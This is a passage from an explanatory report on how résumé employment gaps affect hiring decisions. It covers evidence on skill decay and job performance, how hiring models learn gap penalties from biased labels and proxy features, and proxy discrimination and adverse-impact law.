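Here s₁ to sₖ are the signals, such as months out of work or a test score. Each α converts its signal to the scale of worker quality, and is negative when a higher value suggests a worse worker, as with months out of work. Each h is the signal's precision, one divided by the variance of its noise on that scale. A gap's weight is therefore its precision divided by the total precision of everything the employer knows.

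Suppose an employer has only a gap and a reference to judge a worker by, and the two are equally precise. Each gets a weight of 1/2. If the employer would estimate the worker at 10 points below average from the gap alone, the gap lowers the combined estimate by 5 points. Now the employer adds a skills test three times as precise as either. Counting the gap and the reference as 1 each, the total precision rises from 2 to 5, so the gap's weight drops to 1/5 and the same gap lowers the estimate by 2 points.

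According to MIT Technology Review's *The Machine Readable Workforce* (2013), Xerox used data to widen the range of people it considered for hourly jobs to include the long-term unemployed. Applicants took a 30-minute online test at home, and Xerox stopped looking at the résumés of anyone who scored in the lowest band.

The formula works only if the errors in the signals are independent. Two features calculated from the same dates, such as "longest period without work" and "years of experience", do not have independent errors. If a model treats them as separate signals alongside one equally precise reference, it gives Marsh's missing months a weight of 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2.

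The formula also implies that a recent gap should count less against older applicants, because a longer work history adds more signals. Farber and colleagues found no such pattern in the callbacks they recorded, so the formula is a better guide to how employers should weigh a gap than to how they actually do.

### Whether skills fade

The German data that Cohen and colleagues used are unusual because interviewers tested the same people repeatedly. More than 17,000 people who had registered as unemployed in 2007 and 2008 agreed to take part. They answered questions in mathematics, verbal fluency and memory soon after losing their jobs, and again up to three years later. They also rated themselves on traits such as patience and conscientiousness. Repeated testing avoids the sorting problem, in which people who are out of work for longer may have had weaker skills from the start.

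Scores in mathematics, verbal fluency and memory did not fall during unemployment, and if anything rose slightly. Some self-rated traits, including conscientiousness, showed signs of decline, but they had almost no relation to earnings. The samples were modest, with close to 700 people still unemployed after six months, about 300 after twelve and 150 after three years. Even so, Cohen and colleagues could rule out a skill loss after a year that would correspond to more than a 1% fall in earnings.

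An American survey of people aged 50 and over also showed no decline in skills after job loss. The same tests detected a decline after retirement, so they were capable of detecting one. Well-being did worsen after job loss in both countries, with depression, loneliness and dissatisfaction rising by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Germans who had been out of work for a long time earned about 20% less on their return than those who had the same previous earnings but found work quickly. Since their measured skills had held up, the lower pay more likely reflects how employers saw them, or which jobs they were by then willing to accept, than a decline in how well they worked.

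However, the tests covered general abilities, and most jobs also need particular knowledge. A payroll supervisor, for example, has to know the current tax thresholds and the software. The best evidence on the loss of such knowledge comes from Greek schools. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020) measured what teachers there achieved after a spell without a formal job.

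Education graduates in Greece once joined a waiting list for teaching posts, ordered by the exact date of their degree. Within a given month, that date depended on things like when an oral exam was held or how fast a lecturer marked, so two equally able teachers could wait very different lengths of time. Dinerstein and colleagues compared the national exam results of these teachers' pupils at 22 high schools. Each extra year a teacher had spent without formal employment lowered pupils' scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 48th. It also lowered pupils' chances of university admission by 1.8 percentage points.

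Part of that loss is experience the teachers never gained rather than skill they lost. To separate the two, Dinerstein and colleagues used data for whole school districts and compared teachers who had equal experience but had waited different lengths of time. They estimate that skill fades by 4.3% a year and that a year's experience adds 6.8%. A noisier estimate of the fading, for the more experienced teachers in the 22 schools, is 17.2% a year, so the true rate is uncertain.

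These Greek results show that time away can reduce actual output, but they mostly concern new teachers on temporary contracts, many of whom had barely begun to practise. Cohen and colleagues suggest that unemployment may harm skills more at the start of a career, which would reconcile the Greek findings with their own. The difference between general and job-specific skills might also explain the contrast, but no study has tested the two explanations against each other.

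Manual skills can fade faster. Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. This matters when hiring, for example, a machine operator who trained briefly and then stopped. It is a poor guide to someone who did the work for a decade, because the losses are measured against gains from initial training.

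The evidence on care breaks is only indirect. In *Child penalties in labour market skills*, Jessen, Kinne and Battisti (2026) used adult skills tests from 29 countries to estimate how numeracy changes when people have children. It fell by 0.11 standard deviations for fathers and by a further 0.07 for mothers. Men generally take much shorter breaks than women, so time out of work is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Changes in general skills such as numeracy accounted for at most 10% of the earnings that parents lose.

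How fast people recover lost skills matters as much as how fast they lose them, but the evidence doesn't cover recovery. Marsh has been doing payroll again for more than two years, so she has had time to regain any knowledge she had lost by October 2024. A test of current payroll rules would show whether she has.

### Performance after hiring

The most direct test would follow people with and without gaps into the same jobs and compare their work. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who studied language models' opinions about the workplace in *BiasLab*, know of no published research that has settled whether the two groups perform equally well.

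The closest evidence comes from Evolv, a company that sold hiring assessments. Bloomberg News' *Long-term jobless are strong hires* (2014) describes its analysis of almost 20,000 entry-level call-centre agents at six American employers. About 14% of them had held no full-time job in the five years before they applied. Evolv compared these agents with the rest on time per transaction, customer satisfaction, supervisors' ratings and the share of the day they spent at their desks. It found no statistically significant difference, with or without people who had recently been in school.

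Evolv's chief executive called this "statistical proof" that the two groups are equal, which overstates the result. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and Bloomberg News gives no margins of error. Some of the agents may have worked part-time throughout those five years. The employers had also chosen them from a larger pool, perhaps because they made up for their work history in some other way. Still, five years without a full-time job is an extreme case, and a severe loss of ability would probably have shown up in a sample that large.

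There is much more research on experience, which bears on gaps indirectly because a gap reduces a worker's total experience. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 samples of workers. They found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a worker with more experience than the median has about a 52% chance of performing better than the median. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.07, for experience in similar jobs or tasks. Experience before hiring had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in training.

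Very little evidence therefore supports a model that lowers Marsh's score for her missing months of experience. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when workers had just started a job, although few studies looked at this. If the pattern is real, an employer may notice the effect of a career break during someone's first months in the job and see it shrink afterwards.

Van Iddekinge, Campion and colleagues examined 1,318 managers whose former employer had rehired them, and found that they generally performed about as well as before they left. This is weak evidence of how well someone will work who has been at home for three years and is applying to an employer that doesn't know them. Many rehired people will have worked elsewhere in between, and their employer already knew how they worked.

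### Leaving or being absent again

Whether a gap could predict another depends on its cause. Redundancy is the employer's decision, so it isn't evidence that a worker is ready to leave, and a gap for a degree ends when the course does. Some illnesses do recur, but the dates of a gap don't show which illness caused it. As for Marsh, an applicant's parent can have a stroke whether or not the applicant has already taken time out to care for one, so an unbroken résumé doesn't protect an employer against that.

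The turnover data offer little support for the argument. In the 32 samples with such data, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00 between earlier experience and leaving. The training association ATD reported in 2012 that, in Evolv's study of call-centre agents, those with no recent job often stayed as long as those with steadier histories. ERE's *Once a Job Hopper Not Always a Job Hopper* (2012) reported that the number of recent jobs an agent had held was also unrelated to how long they stayed. Evolv's results come from a single vendor and cover one high-turnover occupation, and none of them measures absence.

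Gaps due to prison raise a separate worry about conduct. *Criminal background and job performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) studied customer-service and sales staff, mostly in call centres, using a hiring consultancy's records from 2008 to 2014. Employees with a criminal record stayed longer than others and were less likely to quit. In sales jobs they were also more likely to leave because of misconduct, but in customer service that difference was smaller and less certain. Minor and colleagues warn that employers are choosier about applicants with a record, so those they hire are presumably better than those they turn away. The study also compares people by criminal record, not by time away from work, and many people with a record have never been in prison.

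### The case for using a weak signal

A defender of gap penalties can accept nearly all of this and still argue that gaps are worth counting. The precision formula gives some weight to any signal with a precision above zero, so an employer who ignores one will choose slightly worse on average. Reading a gap off a résumé takes almost no time, unlike tests and interviews. A firm that makes thousands of hires a year might gain from an advantage too small to notice in any single case.

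Small facts on an application can be useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *In Hiring, Resume Info Could Help Employers Predict Who Will Quit* describes a call-centre study by Breaugh in which people who had applied to the same employer before were more likely to stay. Even a minor drop in turnover could save such an employer a good deal of money. But Breaugh had checked each fact against what employees later did. Most gave mixed results when he compared them with performance reviews, so a fact that sounds relevant may predict very little.

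Callbacks show what employers believe about applicants with gaps, but they don't measure how well those applicants work. People often cite employers' behaviour instead of checking job performance, arguing that recruiters have money at stake and would hardly keep turning away good workers. Van Belle, Di Stasio and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Employers Put Off by Long Spells of Unemployment?*, asked Flemish recruiters to judge fictitious candidates and say what they inferred about each one. Long unemployment put recruiters off mainly because they took it as a sign of low motivation, and to a smaller extent because they assumed other employers had rejected the candidate. The researchers stress that they tested only whether employers hold these beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true.

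The belief about motivation has the same limits as the rejection argument. A half-hearted search takes longer, so a long search is some evidence of a half-hearted one, but a person who was nursing a parent was not searching at all. Experience does not reliably correct a mistaken belief, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done (the selective-labels problem).

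The defender's argument also supports only a small deduction for a gap, which shrinks as better evidence comes in. Many screeners go much further than that. A knock-out filter rejects candidates for the gap alone, regardless of other evidence. In the worked example, a filter that rejected everyone still searching after eight months would turn away 169 people, including 60 strong candidates whom a skills test might have found.

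## How a model trained on past hiring learns to mark gaps down

A supervised model learns from past cases with known outcomes, so it can pick up a penalty for résumé gaps from an employer's records even if nobody writes a rule against gaps. The builder turns each old application into a row of numbers, called features, and gives it a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels, and the finished model applies those weights to new applications.

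Suppose a model is trained to predict recruiters' decisions, and past recruiters tended to reject people with long gaps. A negative weight on gaps makes the model's predictions more accurate, so training will produce one, whether or not the recruiters were right.

### The choice of label

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built screening models from the records of a Fortune 500 company and describe two common training labels. One is the recruiter's decision to interview, which lets a vendor train on every past applicant. The other is whether the person was eventually hired, with a zero for everyone who never got an interview. They used neither, because neither separates a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision, and trained only on people the company had interviewed.

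A hypothetical employer has records of 1,000 applicants, 800 without a gap and 200 with a gap of more than a year. Half of each group would do the job well. The employer hired 160 of the applicants without a gap and 10 of those with one, and 60% of the hires in each group did well.

| Label | No gap | Long gap | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | A gap cuts the chance by three-quarters |
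| Did well, with a zero for everyone not hired | 96 of 800 (12%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | A gap cuts the chance by three-quarters |
| Did well, hires only | 96 of 160 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | A gap makes no difference |

The label in the middle row reproduces the recruiters' penalty in full because it counts 190 rejected people as failures, even though it looks like a measure of performance. Only the last row removes the penalty, by discarding most of the data. The company in Li's case received 48,719 applications in the training period and interviewed 2,617 of the applicants.

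Labels recorded after hiring also contain opinions. Li and colleagues point out that managers' performance ratings can be biased, and a manager who doubts that returners are committed may rate them lower for the same work. Retention depends less on a manager's opinion but can be distorted in other ways. For example, if a firm lays off its newest staff first, people who have just returned to work will have short stays on record.

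A better label doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. An estimated 32% of the applicants Li's supervised model picked for interview would have been hired, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. But Black and Hispanic applicants made up only 4.2% of the model's picks, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters'. The study did not test how the model treated résumé gaps.

### What a recruiter's decision can contain

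For *The Discriminatory Potential of Modern Recruitment Trends* (2021), Kroll, Veit and Ziegler interviewed eight recruiters in Germany in 2017. One, who recruited for IT jobs, admitted to strictly rejecting candidates with a sizeable gap unless they had spent it in further education. The recruiter explained, "the commitment is lacking, and they're out!" A three-year sabbatical was "like a red flag to a bull". Across the interviews, recruiters seemed to take a gap without a reasonable explanation as a sign that the candidate was unprofessional.

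A rejection for a gap looks the same in the records as a rejection for lack of skill. Suppose an employer has ten recruiters with equal shares of the applications. Nine ignore gaps and interview 20% of their applicants. The tenth interviews 20% of applicants without a gap and none of those with one. Across the firm, 20% of applicants without a gap and 18% of those with one get an interview. A model trained on these decisions learns that a gap lowers the chance of an interview by a tenth. It then applies that deduction to every future applicant with a gap, including the nine in ten whose recruiter would have ignored it.

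A rejection label may record the recruiter's guess about what the client wants rather than the recruiter's own view. Outside agencies often earn nothing unless the client hires someone, so they avoid proposing people they expect the client to refuse. Several of the recruiters Kroll and colleagues interviewed described guessing at clients' preferences, mostly about age, sex and origin. A vendor who trains one model on many clients' records would apply those guesses to employers who never had the preferences.

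Eight interviews are too few to show how common such recruiters are, especially since the researchers found some interviewees through others. The audit studies are a better guide to how often employers penalize gaps.

### How the features carry a gap

In *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors*, Wright, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2021) give a rare public example of a model with a gap feature. They collected 635,929 résumés from a job site and predicted whether each person's most recent job was a senior one, such as manager or director. The features included total time worked, number of jobs and longest gap.

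Small choices in their definitions make a large difference. They count a gap only once a later job has ended it, so someone three years into their first period out of work has a gap of zero. They count overlapping jobs separately in total time worked, so a person with two part-time jobs is credited with experience twice as fast as a person with one full-time job.

The largest gap had a negative weight in all 16 sectors. The weight was strongest in manufacturing (−0.131), business management (−0.128) and education (−0.118). In a few sectors, such as construction and public safety, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Total time worked had a positive weight in every sector, and in 14 it was at least twice as large as the gap's. A gap therefore usually counts twice in this model, once as a gap and once as lost working time. However, the label was a job title, so these weights describe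 who reaches senior posts, not employers' decisions or how well anyone worked.

Deleting the gap feature is the obvious repair, but other features can replace it. Helen Marsh started her first payroll job 171 months before she applied for the manager's post, and she has worked for 141 of those months. Subtracting one from the other gives her 30-month gap. Suppose a model deducts 0.02 points for each month out of work, which costs her 0.6 points. The builder deletes the gap column and retrains the model on the same labels. If C is the number of months since the first job and W the number of months worked, the model can recover the old penalty exactly:

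−0.02 × (C − W) = −0.02 × C + 0.02 × W

For Marsh this comes to −3.42 + 2.82, or −0.6 again. One of the new weights appears to reward experience and the other to favour people earlier in their careers, so neither looks like a gap penalty.

The match is exact only when the gap is measured as total time out of work and the model adds up weighted features, but more flexible models can combine columns in similar ways. Columns that aren't totals can also reveal gaps. A graduation year roughly marks the start of a career, and the date of the last job is enough to reveal a current gap. Measures of recent experience also reflect a current gap. If a model halves the credit for a job every two years after it ends, someone who left work 30 months ago keeps 42% of the credit for that job. A model that processes text can also learn from phrases such as "returning to work" or "full-time care".

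### The Amazon recruiting tool

Amazon's engineers ran into this problem with words. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project.

In 2014, a team in Edinburgh began building programs to review résumés and find the best candidates. The team grew to about a dozen people, and its tool gave each candidate one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire them.

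Amazon's team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years. Dastin does not report exactly what outcome the models learned to predict.

By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing in various programming languages. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

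Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The people Dastin interviewed said this didn't rule out the models sorting candidates in other, potentially discriminatory ways. For example, the verb "executed" doesn't indicate a candidate's sex to a human reader, so an engineer looking for biased terms would probably pass over it.

Besides being biased, Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one person said a new team had formed to try again with a focus on diversity.

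Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems but said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". According to Dastin's sources, recruiters had looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but had never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. It is therefore unclear how much the tool affected anyone's application.

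The Amazon case shows how a model can learn a preference that nobody wrote down, and how that preference can persist after its most obvious signs are removed. It is not evidence that Amazon's system, or any other, penalized gaps. Neither Dastin's report nor the American Civil Liberties Union's account, which names the same words, verbs and colleges, mentions employment gaps.

The trade site ERE reported in December 2022 that a later Amazon tool looked for applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing current employees. An internal Amazon paper from 2021 found no evidence of adverse impact (a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group). Performance is a better standard than past hiring decisions, but a sample of successful employees includes only people the old process selected. If that process kept out people with gaps, few of the résumés in the sample will show one.

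### Selective labels

Training only on people the employer hired runs into the selective-labels problem. The data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can find out whether a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail would have come back for trial.

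The missing outcomes can lead a model to rate applicants with gaps too low or too high. Take again the 200 applicants with long gaps, 100 of whom would do well, and suppose the employer hires ten of them. The model learns from how these ten perform relative to hires without gaps, 60% of whom did well, so its rating of gaps depends on how the employer chose the ten.

| How the employer chose among people with gaps | Hires who did well | What the model learns |
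|---|---|---|
| By the same standard as everyone else | 6 of 10 | A gap makes no difference |
| Only with a strong personal recommendation | 9 of 10 | A gap is a good sign |
| Only for night shifts that nobody else wanted | 3 of 10 | A gap is a bad sign |
| Hired none | No hires | Nothing |

The 200 applicants are the same people in every row. The model goes wrong in the middle two rows because its data don't record the recommendation or the shift. Even in the top row, six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. In the bottom row, depending on its design, the model may ignore gaps or extend a trend from shorter gaps to lengths that don't appear in its training data.

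A standard correction gives extra weight to hires from groups the employer seldom hired. If the employer hired 10 of 200 applicants with gaps, each of those hires counts as 20 people. This assumes that the 10 hires resemble the 190 rejected applicants in everything the records leave out, and it fails if the employer hired none. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the same two conditions for a definite answer. Selection must be as good as random among people with the same recorded facts, and everyone must have had some chance of being selected. When the person deciding saw information the model lacks, the data may support only a range of answers.

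De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. They propose using experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes in cases where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version of the method in simulations with different assumptions about the experts' shared biases. The method did best in every case except the one its designers had identified as its failure mode. It looks risky for résumé gaps. Recruiters who all reject applicants with a three-year break may agree only because they share a prejudice, and using their decisions as labels would then reintroduce the penalty.

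An employer can learn more from disagreement among recruiters. The company Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants whom strict recruiters passed did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters passed, which suggests that the strict recruiters weren't spotting real faults that the records missed. An employer with a few recruiters who ignore gaps can use the same approach to learn about people whom the others would reject, unless a knock-out filter removes those people first.

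Li and colleagues knew of no commercial hiring tool that corrected for selection. The most direct remedy is to interview some applicants whom the model would turn down, which creates the missing evidence.

### A model trained on teachers' work histories

The most useful test of what work histories can predict is *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance* (Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues, 2018), which used 16,071 applications for teaching posts in the Minneapolis public schools. According to the University of Minnesota, the district hired 2,225 of the applicants, who had applied between 2007 and 2013. The labels were outcomes after hiring: pupils' test-score gains (the teacher's "value-added"), ratings by expert observers, pupils' evaluations, and whether and why the teacher left.

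The researchers built three main measures from the application forms.

- Relevance compares past jobs with teaching. A classifier matched each job title and description to an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the skills and knowledge that occupations need. The researchers then calculated the distance between that occupation and teaching, and averaged it over all the applicant's jobs, with more weight on recent and long-held ones.
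- Tenure history compares the time spent in each job with the median for that occupation. Two years may be a long stay for a waiter and a short one for a head teacher.
- Reasons for leaving came from the applicants' own words. The researchers sorted a small sample by hand, then trained a classifier to place the rest in four groups: involuntary departures, leaving a bad job, moving to a better one, and other reasons, such as a spouse's move.

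Sajjadiani and colleagues also used a Heckman correction to address selective labels. One equation estimates each applicant's chance of being hired, and a second uses that estimate to adjust the prediction of performance. The method needs a variable that affects hiring but not later performance. They used the number and quality of the other applicants each person happened to compete against, since weak competition makes an applicant more likely to get the job without making them a better teacher.

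A 2019 presentation by Sajjadiani and colleagues includes the average length of an applicant's gaps among the features. Gap length had a weight close to zero for all three measures of teachers' performance, at 0.02 for value-added and 0.01 each for observers' ratings and pupils' evaluations. Teachers with longer average gaps were also no quicker to leave. Reasons for leaving past jobs predicted performance far more strongly. A history of leaving bad jobs had weights between −0.11 and −0.17 on the three measures, and a history of moving to better jobs had a weight of 0.09 on each.

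This is some of the best evidence that a model can use a work history without penalizing gaps, but it covers only one occupation in one district. An average can also hide a long break. Someone who changed jobs three times, twice without a pause and once after 30 months, has an average gap of only 10 months. Stated reasons for leaving may also become less reliable if applicants learn to write that they left for something better.

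The study also shows that the choice of label changes which applicants the model recommends. It compared hires the model would have recommended with hires it would not have. When the model was trained to predict value-added, the recommended teachers scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on that measure and stayed about half a year longer. When it was trained to predict retention, they stayed three and a half years longer, but their advantage in value-added fell to 0.14 standard deviations, and observers and pupils rated them lower than the other hires.

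Sajjadiani and colleagues report that the model would have chosen better teachers than the district did, and that its choices would have been unrelated to sex or race. The claim about better teachers goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the comparison could include only people the district had hired. To check the claim about sex and race, the researchers had to infer them for the 37% of applicants who had not stated them.

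### Reducing the penalty

Training the model on performance after hiring instead of recruiters' decisions does the most to remove a learned penalty, but it is also the hardest change to make. The employer must wait months or years for results and will have far fewer cases to train on. A small employer may never have enough, though it could pool data with others whose jobs and performance measures are comparable with its own.

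A builder who has to keep the old label can limit the information in the features. Capping experience at ten years gives Marsh the same credit as someone who has worked for 14 years without a break, because both are over the limit. The model can no longer distinguish ten years from twenty-five, but experience predicts performance so weakly that this should make its predictions only slightly worse in most jobs. The cap doesn't help someone with four years' experience and a two-year break. The builder must also remove or coarsen the dates from which the model could work out the gap.

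A builder can also keep the gap feature during training and set it to zero for everyone when scoring. If the builder deletes the column before training, part of the penalty moves to the remaining features, because people with gaps tend to have less experience. Keeping the column allows its own weight to account for that part, which is removed when the column is set to zero. Marsh would get back her 0.6 points but would still have 30 fewer months of experience than someone with no break. The method fails if the model also has both months worked and months since the first job, because it can then divide the penalty among the three columns in any number of ways.

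All these repairs make the model worse at predicting what recruiters did, so a builder who compares versions by their accuracy on past decisions will tend to choose the one with the penalty. But when the label is a biased decision, a gap feature can improve the measured accuracy and still make the model worse at finding good workers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widespread view that a model should get all the available data because useless features do no harm. That view assumes the label is sound. The builder needs to compare the versions against job performance at least once, even if only a few hundred hires have a record of it.

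To check whether a penalty remains, the builder can train a second model to predict from the remaining features which applicants have had a gap of over a year. If its predictions are much better than chance, those features still contain information about gaps, though the screener may not be using it. Rescoring applications with altered dates shows whether the screener uses it. Extending Marsh's first payroll employment to September 2024 closes her gap and raises her experience to 171 months, so the change in her score shows the full effect of her break. Moving the start of her career to March 2015 and removing the break leaves her experience at 141 months, so the change in score comes mostly from the gap itself, although the later start also makes her look younger. In both versions the builder must recalculate every feature that depends on the dates, because changing only a gap column would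 show no effect in a model that derives the penalty from other features.

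## When a gap stands in for sex, age or disability, and what the law says

A screener that never receives an applicant's sex, age or health status can still disadvantage people because of them, since a résumé gap carries some information about all three. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months, and 30% of the women and 12% of the men who apply have one. If equal numbers of women and men apply, 71% of those rejected under the rule are women. Whether the rule counts as proxy discrimination depends on how the term is defined, and the main accounts define it differently.

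### What makes a gap a proxy

In the broadest sense, proxy discrimination occurs when a rule doesn't mention a protected trait but disadvantages people who have it by acting on something that tends to go with that trait.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), describe proxies as one of several ways a model can produce unequal results. Facts that help a model decide well can also reveal who belongs to a protected group, so the results can be unequal even without intent or errors in the data. On this account, a gap penalty raises the problem even if people with gaps do perform worse, because it falls mainly on women. Barocas and Selbst doubt that American law would stop such a model, since the employer could argue that it predicts something relevant to the job. They also describe masking, in which an employer hides a deliberate preference behind a neutral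 criterion. For example, an employer that wanted to avoid hiring mothers could adopt a six-month limit on gaps.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use a narrower definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the employer at least partly because of its link with the protected trait. Suppose a firm wants to avoid people who will take parental leave, and women there take more of it. If a past childcare gap helps the firm's model predict leave mainly because it identifies women, penalizing the gap is proxy discrimination. If a gap predicts that a machine operator has lost speed, and does so equally for men and women, the firm may still reject more women by penalizing it, but this is not proxy discrimination under their definition.

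Prince and Schwarcz do not require intent for proxy discrimination either. If a trait predicts the outcome and the builder withholds it from the model, they expect the model to discriminate by proxy, because training finds other features that carry the same information.

Computer scientists have tried to state the idea precisely enough to test. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For gaps, one chain might run from sex to childcare, from childcare to the gap, and from the gap to the score. A proxy is a feature that the protected trait affects and that should not influence the decision. If G is the length of the gap in months and R is the score, a model without proxy discrimination satisfies

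P(R | do(G = 0)) = P(R | do(G = 30))

and the same for every other pair of lengths. The "do" means that someone sets the gap to that length and leaves its causes alone, which is different from comparing people who happen to have different gaps. Under this definition, changing Helen Marsh's gap from 30 months to none must not move her expected score.

Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for "resolving" features, which a protected trait affects but which people accept as a fair basis for a decision. For a surgeon, recent practice might be such a feature. The main disagreement about gaps is whether they are proxies or resolving features. The equation cannot be used to determine which, so people have to decide before they do the calculation.

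*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as any part of a model that, when measured, is strongly associated with the protected trait and substantially influences the result. The definition covers intermediate calculations as well as inputs, so it would catch a model that has no gap column but calculates the gap by subtracting months worked from months since the first job. A person then judges whether using the proxy is justified.

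| Account | If the gap only reveals the trait | If the gap predicts performance independently |
|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst | A proxy problem | Still a proxy problem, but one the law may permit |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy discrimination | Unequal impact without proxy discrimination |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Depends on whether the builder classes the gap as a proxy or as resolving | The same |
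| Datta and colleagues | A proxy if the association and influence are large enough | The same, though a reviewer may find the use justified |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most useful for an employer deciding whether a gap feature has any merit, because it depends on where the feature's predictive power comes from. Datta's is easier for an auditor to apply, because it requires no data on job performance.

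### Telling the two cases apart

Suppose a firm records which hires do well in their first year. Of its hires with a long gap, 60% have a disability, compared with 10% of its hires without a long gap. The same overall results could arise in two ways.

| Share of hires who do well | The gap only reveals the disability | The gap predicts independently |
|---|---|---|
| Disability and gap | 50% | 58% |
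| Disability, no gap | 50% | 68% |
| No disability, gap | 70% | 58% |
| No disability, no gap | 70% | 68% |
| Everyone with a gap | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone without a gap | 68% | 68% |

A firm that doesn't record disability sees only the last two rows, where a gap appears to cost ten points in either case. With the trait recorded, it can fit a simple model:

chance of doing well = a + b × gap + c × disability

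In the first case, b is zero and c is −20 points. In the second, b is −10 points and c is zero. In real data, both will usually be nonzero.

For this comparison, the firm needs data on the trait and the gap, a measure of performance that doesn't depend on a manager's prejudices, and enough people with each combination of trait and gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference among hires without a disability, it would need about 360 with a gap and 360 without. Few employers have that many hires in one job. The selective-labels problem also applies, because the firm can't observe how the people it rejected would have performed.

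Undisclosed disabilities can also mislead the firm. If many hires with a health condition don't disclose it, the "no disability" group will include some of them, and they will be more likely than the rest of the group to have gaps. A gap will then seem to predict performance independently of disability when it is still a sign of illness. Even if disabled hires do perform worse, the reason may be only that the firm refused them flexible hours or a suitable desk.

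### The four-fifths calculation

American employers usually begin with a simpler comparison that needs no performance data. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. In the opening example, 70% of women and 88% of men pass the six-month rule:

0.70 ÷ 0.88 = 0.795

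The result rounds to 0.80 but is just under four-fifths, and federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If 29% of women had long gaps instead of 30%, the ratio would be 0.807 and the rule would pass the four-fifths test, though it would still reject women at more than twice the rate of men.

The guideline also doesn't account for chance. If 7 of 10 women and 9 of 10 men pass, the ratio is 0.78, but a difference at least that large would arise more than half the time even if the screening rule treated both groups alike. If 830 of 1,000 women and 880 of 1,000 men pass, the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 600 tries. Under the Uniform Guidelines, smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant,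 and courts often rely on significance tests.

For a model that ranks applicants, the ratio depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Suppose a gap penalty lowers women's scores by an average of 0.2 standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve. If half the men make the cut-off, 42% of the women do, a ratio of 0.84. If only 5% of the men make it, about 3.3% of the women do, and the ratio falls to 0.65 with the same model.

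Pooling jobs can also hide a failure. In this invented firm, the ratio is 0.71 for the technical jobs but 0.98 for all jobs together.

| Jobs | Women who pass | Men who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 1.00 |
| Technical | 60 of 100 (60%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 0.71 |
| All | 420 of 500 (84%) | 430 of 500 (86%) | 0.98 |

Audits of real hiring tools may have a similar weakness. Stanford research cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) found that a tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out some groups.

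In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence for a test that shuts out a protected group at an earlier stage, so an employer can't excuse a filter by evening out the numbers later. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so a good ratio for women doesn't show whether the filter is fair to a 58-year-old or someone recovering from cancer.

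### What an employer must prove under Title VII

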